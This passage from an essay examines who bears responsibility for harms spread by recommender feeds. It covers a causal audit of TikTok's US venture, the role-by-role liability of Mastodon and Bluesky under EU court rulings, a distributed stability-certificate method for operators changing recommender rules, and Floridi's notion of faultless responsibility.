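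Testing one control at a time found only 0.4 to 7.5 per cent of the instances in which a control was responsible. An engineer who switched off controls one at a time and saw no effect would wrongly conclude that almost none of them mattered. Scoring each control by its average contribution across all combinations was also unreliable. With one common score of this kind, the top-ranked control was responsible in only 25 to 61 per cent of the missing-item cases that had a responsible control.

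The findings also depended on how the nominations were combined, a design detail that users would rarely notice. Between any two methods, at most 2.4 per cent of cases differed in whether an item appeared. But for items missing under both, the sets of responsible routes differed by 21 to 54 per cent, on a scale where 0 means identical sets and 100 means no route in common. A company could therefore change which team is blamed in an audit without visibly changing the feed.

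The calculations are reliable, as a separately written program reproduced all 9.1 million outcomes the researchers checked. Applying the method to TikTok would be much harder. Even thirty on-off controls would require more than a billion combinations. The audit leaves out the ranking model, which is central to the American dispute. It also gives each control one owner, whereas ByteDance may have designed a TikTok model that the venture trained. Because the audit keeps the trained models fixed, it covers only one turn of the feedback loop. If one route had spent months showing a user miracle cures, and the other eight had learned from her clicks, the audit would not measure that earlier influence.

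### Power without knowledge

Li and colleagues do not claim that their audit establishes blame or legal liability, and the insulin video illustrates why. Suppose the patient would have stayed well if either ByteDance had written different ranking code or the venture had removed the video after 400 users reported it. Each factor was decisive and so has a degree of 1, but only the venture knew about the video and ignored the reports.

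Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect given what they know. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Applying this definition to a company still requires deciding whether to count what it knew or what it should have found out.

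A contract can affect what each company knows. Oracle might be able to read the code but not change it. The venture might see the harm but have no right to alter the objective, while ByteDance might have that right but not see the harm. Each would lack something that the lift operator had, and each could blame the others. Matthias's responsibility gap arises because nobody could foresee what a learning machine would do, but this gap would come from a contract whose negotiators could have foreseen the problem.

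Part of this separation has a good reason, since the 2024 law was meant to keep Americans' data away from ByteDance. The venture could still send ByteDance weekly totals of harmful recommendations without names, but regular advice on how to improve the ranking might be cooperation that the law forbids. A better solution is to give the venture, which sees the harm, full power to change the objective.

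In *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*, a paper for the Egyptian digital rights group Masaar, Rana (2026) proposes a standard that takes such contracts into account. Under this standard, a company's responsibility to respect human rights grows with its control over a system's design, the system's data, and the dealings with clients and suppliers. It also grows if the company can foresee or reduce the harm, or if it alone holds the evidence that injured people need. Rana's example is iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a claim that its hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. Rejected applicants could not see the rule or the records that would have revealed it.

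Unlike the 1/(1 + *k*) formula, Masaar's standard counts knowledge and evidence as well as causes. Under it, a company could not reduce its responsibility by adding redundant components. For the insulin video, the venture would have to keep records of how the video reached the patient, and ByteDance would have to disclose what the licence lets the venture change. However, the standard is too vague to use for dividing compensation, because it doesn't specify how to weigh control over design against control over data. Rana does not present it as a rule of automatic liability.

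A duty to disclose doesn't need such precision. If the venture argues in its defence that it had no power to change the objective, it should have to produce the licence clause that prevented the change.

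## Bluesky and Mastodon: networks without a single operator

The venture that runs TikTok in the United States has a licence that defines what it may change, even if the public hasn't read the terms. On Mastodon and Bluesky, the parties that store, rank and display a post may have no contract with one another and may never have been in touch. Their software exchanges data through a protocol, which is a published set of technical rules, and anyone whose software follows them can take part.

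### One post on Mastodon

Mastodon is free software for running a social network on one's own server. Volunteers, universities, public bodies and companies run thousands of these servers, which exchange posts through a protocol called ActivityPub. Suppose a former patient with an account on one of them falsely claims in a post that a dentist in Lyon reuses needles.

The patient's server stores the post and sends a copy to every server where the patient has a follower. Each server adds its copy to those followers' home feeds, which show the newest posts first. A follower who boosts the post, Mastodon's term for sharing, passes it on to their own followers. The accusation's reach therefore depends mostly on how many people boost it. Mastodon also has a page of trending posts, which each server's software selects by recent reactions, but users have to open it themselves.

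The administrator of the patient's server can delete the original post. That server then notifies the others, and Mastodon's software normally deletes their copies, though nobody can force a server to do so. Other administrators can delete the copy on their own server or block the patient's whole server, but none of them can remove the post everywhere. They may not see every reaction, since a like goes to the author's server and not to all the servers that hold a copy.

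### The same post on Bluesky

Bluesky's AT Protocol divides the work of a Mastodon server into separate roles. A data host stores the patient's post. A relay collects new posts from many hosts and broadcasts them as a single stream. An indexing service reads the stream, keeps its own copy of the post, counts its likes and sorts the replies into threads.

A Bluesky user can read posts in chronological order or choose a custom feed ranked by a program called a feed generator. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes this process for a feed of academic recommendations. When someone opens the feed, Bluesky sends the generator a request with a token that identifies the user. The generator returns an ordered list of post identifiers, and the app displays the posts in that order. Because the result looks like an ordinary feed, the user may not realise that a stranger's server ranked it. Labelling services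 can also mark a post, for example as spam, so that apps hide it or add a warning.

| Role | What it can do about the post | What it can learn about reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Data host | Delete the original | Its own users' likes and reposts |
| Relay | Stop passing on the patient's posts | The public likes and reposts it carries |
| Indexing service | Hide the post in every app that relies on it | All public likes and reposts, and which feeds its users request |
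| Feed generator | Leave the post out of its own feed | Public likes and reposts, and who opens the feed |
| Labelling service | Attach a warning, which apps may ignore | Public likes and reposts, and reports from users |
| App | Refuse to display the post | What its users tap and how long they look |

Likes are public on Bluesky, so an outsider can build a recommender without asking the company for data. Researchers can also read these likes from the stream, whereas they might need a regulator's help to get similar records from TikTok. But the stream doesn't show how long people looked at a post, or which rule a feed generator was using on a particular day.

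### Many feeds on a few services

One party can fill several roles. According to Hof's *The Algorithm, Singular* (2026), the company behind Bluesky runs every part of the infrastructure, while another organisation, Eurosky, runs a data host but does not yet have its own indexing service. On Mastodon, the non-profit that develops the software also runs the largest server, mastodon.social.

The most detailed counts of Bluesky's custom feeds date from 2024, when the network was much smaller, so they may not describe it today. *Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network's structure, counted 39,639 feeds by 18,352 creators. On average, a feed had only two likes, but a person who liked any feeds liked more than 14. A small group of enthusiasts seems to have explored many feeds, although people can also use a feed without liking it.

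Three services hosted 95.8 per cent of Bluesky's feed generators, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), and one of them, Skyfeed, hosted 85.86 per cent. A fault at Skyfeed could have disabled most of the network's feeds at once. The number of feeds a service hosts is a poor measure of its influence, however. Goodfeeds hosted 4.36 per cent of the generators, but those generators supplied 35.6 per cent of the posts in all feeds and received 1.2 per cent of the likes.

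Personalised feeds that their creators ran themselves made up 0.09 per cent of the total. Many of the others probably applied one rule to everyone, such as showing all posts that mention pottery. A feed like that doesn't learn from a reader's reactions, so it isn't a recommender in the usual sense. Bluesky's own Discover feed is personalised, so it matters much more to the feedback loop than its share of the feeds would suggest.

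*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) combined an analysis of all public feeds with interviews with 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools. Some creators used a common tool, while others built their own infrastructure or selection rules. This affects who controls a feed, because a creator who uses someone else's tool can choose only among the rules it offers.

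### The control test, role by role

Suppose a company earns money from running a Bluesky feed of the most argued-about posts, and the feed puts the accusation against the dentist at the top. Under the June 2026 judgment of the Court of Justice, a host in the European Union can lose its exemption from liability if its algorithm determines, in the host's own interest, how users' content spreads. Hof, who is not a lawyer but consulted one, argues that this test assumes one algorithm and one operator. He applies it separately to the data host, the indexing service, the feed generator and the app. The same reasoning extends to the relay and the labelling service.

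| Role | Does it have a hosting exemption? | Does it control how the post spreads? |
|---|---|---|
| Data host | Yes, until it learns that the post is illegal | No, it only stores the post |
| Relay | Probably not, though a separate exemption for transmission may apply | No, it broadcasts everything |
| Indexing service | Uncertain, because it collects posts on its own initiative | Probably not, since the Court exempts plain indexing |
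| Feed generator | No, because it doesn't store the post | Yes |
| Labelling service | No, because it doesn't store the post | Hardly, unless apps hide what it labels |
| App | No, because it neither stores nor ranks | No, it shows the feed the user chose |

Only the feed generator clearly meets the test for control, and it has no exemption to lose. Hof concludes that the test affects almost nobody on such a network.

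The dentist can still sue the company that runs the feed, but under national law, which differs between countries. Hof compares the company's position to that of search engines, which the European exemptions also left out and which courts treated inconsistently for two decades. Neither the company nor a retired teacher who runs a feed as a hobby can rely on the rule that protects a host until someone reports illegal content. A hobbyist who only ranks posts may therefore have less protection than a large company that only stores them, despite being much less able to pay for a lawyer.

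Hof underestimates the indexing service in arguing that only the data host could stop the post from spreading, and that the party that could act is therefore not the one that amplified it. A feed generator supplies only identifiers. If the indexing service refuses to supply the matching post, the post disappears from every app that relies on that service, whichever feed the user has chosen. As long as most people use Bluesky's own index, Bluesky can remove the accusation for nearly all of them. A court may also treat Bluesky's host, index, app and Discover feed as one service, as Hof acknowledges.

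His objection is stronger for a network with many independent indexes, because a court order against one feed doesn't bind the others. In March 2025, a higher court in Frankfurt required Meta to search for equivalent copies of a fake advertisement once it had received a specific report, according to ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook*. Meta can search all of Facebook, but a data host can search only its own server, and the patient could repost the accusation from another server.

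### Readers whom no single feed reached

The company can also say that people would have seen the accusation anyway. Suppose five feeds show it to 62,500 people. Each feed has 5,000 readers who see it nowhere else, and the other 37,500 people each see it in two feeds. If any one feed had dropped the post, only 5,000 fewer people would have seen it. Across all five feeds, these losses add up to 25,000 people. The other 37,500 would still have seen the accusation if any single feed had dropped it.

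Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, each of the two feeds would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for an overlapping reader. A simpler principle, that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, would leave no one responsible, because neither feed could have prevented the outcome alone. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) and *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) both study such gaps in responsibility using imaginary polluting factories, comparing those that act at the same time with those that act in turn.

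The order matters for feeds too. If four operators have already publicly dropped the accusation, the fifth can no longer claim that its readers would have seen it elsewhere. Operators currently decide without knowing what the others have done.

The dentist could also use data protection law. Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, gives the example of a false Bluesky post about a politician. If the politician complains that the post misuses her personal data, she can argue that Bluesky has no exemption for hosting it unknowingly and must filter uploads. Keller warns that platforms would then remove a great deal of lawful speech. The advantage for the dentist is that such a claim reaches the party that stores the post. But it would put the heaviest duties on the host, which did nothing to spread the accusation, and a volunteer who runs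 a small Mastodon server could not check every upload.

### Choosing an algorithm

When the Frankfurt Regional Court ruled against Meta in September, it contrasted Meta's feeds with chronological ones and named Mastodon and Bluesky as examples. The court distinguished Meta from providers that "essentially leave the selection of displayed content to their users" (translated in Hof, 2026, *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*), and thought that purely chronological feeds would probably qualify.

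The description of Bluesky is wrong, since it has had custom feeds and the personalised Discover feed since 2023. Even Mastodon is not purely chronological if one counts its page of trending posts. But Hof finds the court's reasoning useful. If the exemption depends on leaving the selection to users, a feed whose algorithm they choose might qualify just as a chronological feed does, though the court did not decide that question.

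This argument works well for Bluesky's indexing service when a user picks a stranger's feed, because Bluesky then neither sets the ranking nor chooses it for the user. It is weak for Discover, which Bluesky ranks much as Meta ranks its feed. Being able to switch feeds doesn't change who wrote Discover's rules, and it matters even less if most people never switch. Choosing an algorithm is also a much vaguer choice than following an account. Someone who opens a feed of popular posts has agreed to see whatever is popular, but hasn't chosen to read any particular post, such as an accusation that a dentist reuses needles.

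### Several operators and one margin

Control theorists' designs for recommenders usually give one controller access to every user's opinions. *Local Certificate Repair for Asynchronous Controller Updates in Recommender Systems* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) divides this controller among several operators. Each operator controls recommendations for its own group of users and reads data only about those users and people close to them in the network. Operators can change their rules at different times, so the network passes through combinations of rules that nobody designed as a whole.

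The method starts from a certificate, a mathematical guarantee about the existing controller. The list *z* contains the users' opinions, the matrix *M* describes how they change under the current recommendations, and *W* assigns a cost to them at each moment. The certificate is a matrix *P* that satisfies

*PM* + *M*ᵀ*P* + *W* ≤ −*Σ*,

where *M*ᵀ is *M* with its rows and columns exchanged. The quantity *z*ᵀ*Pz* works like stored energy. The inequality ensures that it falls faster than costs accumulate, so opinions settle at neutral and the total future cost cannot exceed the energy stored now. *Σ* is the margin, which measures how much can change before the guarantee fails.

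With a single opinion, the matrices are ordinary numbers. If the opinion fades towards neutral at a rate of 1, then *M* = −1. With *P* = 1 and *W* = 1, the left side is −2 + 1 = −1, so the margin is 1.0. For an opinion that starts at 1, the certificate guarantees a total cost of at most 1, and the actual cost is 0.5.

Two operators each plan a change that would slow the fading by 0.3. Each change uses 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 of the margin. Either change alone passes with 0.4 to spare, but together they fail because they need 1.2 and the margin is only 1. The opinion would still fade, at a rate of 0.4, but its total cost would be 1.25, which is above the certified limit. Four such changes would make the opinion grow without limit, even though each would pass if checked separately.

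Mariano and Frasca prevent this with a joint admission test. An operator must reserve part of the margin before making a change, and both pending and active changes count against the margin. After the first operator reserves 0.6, only 0.4 is left, so the second has to wait, plan a smaller change or repair the certificate.

A repair increases *P*, which weakens the promise so that it still holds. In this example, each operator can offset its own change by adding 0.3 to *P*. Each repair also interacts with each change, which uses 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18 of the margin per pair, or 0.72 for all four pairs. Both changes now pass, and the certificate's promised limit on cost rises from 1 to 1.6. A cap on *P* stops operators from weakening the promise indefinitely.

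In a large network, an exact repair would involve almost every user, because users influence their neighbours, who influence theirs. Mariano and Frasca stop the calculation after a few steps and use part of the margin to cover the remaining error. More steps reduce this error but involve more users, which increases the interactions between operators.

The paper's numerical example has 240 users in a ring and 60 operators with four users each. Forty operators put more weight on engagement, and the users of ten other operators become less attached to their original beliefs. All 50 operators then adjust their recommendations. Without repairs, the margin for the final rules falls to −0.04, so the old certificate fails. Repairs that extend one or two steps fail the admission test, but three-step repairs pass and restore the margin to 0.05. Each operator reads data about at most 14 users.

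The updates lower the expected cost by 20 per cent, from 112.88 under the old rules to 90.22, and local data are enough to guarantee a reduction of at least 12 per cent. Redesigning the rules for all users together would lower the cost to 80.88, so the local updates achieve about 71 per cent of the possible reduction. But the cost formula rewards engagement, and 40 operators had just increased that reward. The certificate guarantees that opinions remain stable and limits the cost, but it doesn't guarantee that users are better off.

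### What open networks would need

The method needs no central coordinator, because each operator keeps the margin records for its own users. But every operator must follow the same protocol for admitting changes, since one that ignores the reservations could use up the margin that others had counted on. The AT Protocol has no rules for admitting changes. It specifies how a feed generator receives a request and returns a list, but the generator's creator can rewrite the ranking without telling anyone.

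The model also gives each user exactly one operator. That resembles Mastodon, where each account has one home server, but most Mastodon feeds have no recommender to control. On Bluesky, where custom recommenders are common, one person may open five feeds in an evening, and no feed creator is solely responsible for what that person sees.

Before any operator could reserve anything, someone would have to produce the first certificate for the whole network. That requires knowing how users influence each other and using the same cost formula for everyone. The creators of a political feed and a pottery feed are unlikely to agree on a formula. The set of users must also stay fixed, but people join and leave real networks every day.

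Even if everyone cooperated, the protocol does not guarantee that a waiting operator ever gets to make its change. A rival could reserve most of the margin for a change it did not intend to make. Somebody would then need the authority to cancel reservations, which would restore some of the central power that open networks try to avoid.

### Responsibility without fault

The two changes of 0.6 are harmless alone and harmful together. In 2016, the philosopher Luciano Floridi used the term "distributed moral action" for a good or bad outcome that arises from morally neutral local interactions. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) summarises his argument that a combination of neutral actions need not be neutral, though standard ethics usually treats it as such. In the tragedy of the commons, for example, one farmer who grazes another cow does no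 noticeable damage, but a hundred who do so ruin the pasture.

Floridi proposes holding every party that causally contributed to an outcome fully responsible for it, whatever each intended or knew. He calls this faultless responsibility. The process works backwards from the outcome, as in neural network training, where an error in the output passes back through the network and adjusts each part. He also models it on strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for a dangerous product even if it took every care. Each party is responsible by default but can rebut this. Floridi also separates who is responsible from who deserves punishment.

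For the false accusation, the data host, relay, indexing service, app, all five feeds and the people who reposted it would each start out fully responsible. This would close the gap in responsibility for the 37,500 overlapping readers, because no feed could excuse itself by blaming another. It would also give every party a reason to work with the others to prevent the next case, since none could avoid responsibility by showing its own part was innocent.

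Many philosophers would object that responsibility requires fault. Cooper and colleagues follow Joel Feinberg, who defined blame as causing harm through a faulty action. On this view, someone who injures an attacker in self-defence may not be to blame. The relay broadcasts millions of posts a day without selecting any of them, so it seems no more at fault than a telephone company whose customers slander each other.

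If Floridi replies that he is not assigning blame, it is unclear what full responsibility requires of the relay's operator. Having to pay the dentist would be a punishment in practice, and if the operator only has to regret the outcome, the proposal changes nothing. Holding everyone equally responsible may also weaken each party's reason to act, which is the problem of many hands again. Volunteers are likely to respond to strict liability by closing their servers, leaving the network to companies that can afford insurance.

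Floridi's proposal is more convincing for accountability than for liability. Every party that helped carry the accusation could reasonably be required to record its part, receive complaints and explain its decision. But damages should depend on what each party could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, as with Meta's fake advertisements. The feed's operator would probably have to pay damages if it ignored a well-supported complaint, while the relay could rebut the presumption by showing that it never selected the post.

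### Who can leave and who can act

Bluesky users who dislike a feed can switch to another in seconds and keep the same friends, which no setting on TikTok allows to the same degree. Feed creators can try objectives other than engagement without asking a company. If a new owner of Bluesky changed the Discover feed to favour one party, users could move to feeds that the owner doesn't rank. But switching may not undo a feed's earlier influence. On X, people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed, and Bluesky users also keep their follow lists when they change feeds.

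Leaving a feed also protects only the person who leaves. The dentist may not even have an account, and she suffers because other people stay in feeds they enjoy. Being able to choose a different algorithm resolves many complaints users have about their own feeds, but it doesn't help her.

Before the 2020 election, Meta could change its ranking for all its users in the United States within days. Nobody can do this across Mastodon, whether to slow a false rumour or to promote one. The company behind Bluesky still has much of this power because it runs the main index, but every independent index that succeeds will reduce it. Losing this central control is a disadvantage in an emergency, though people who distrust whoever holds it may think the loss worthwhile.

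A shared system for legal notices would recover part of what is lost without a single operator, and would not put anyone in charge of the ranking. The dentist could identify the accusation and attach her evidence in one notice, sent through the same stream that carries the posts. The operator of each host, index and feed would make its own decision and publish it. No operator could later claim ignorance, and the operator of the last feed to keep the post would know that it was the last. Labelling services already distribute judgements about posts in a similar way. Some people would misuse the system to silence accurate criticism, so the patient would need a chance to reply, and operators should be free to reject a notice that no court has confirmed.
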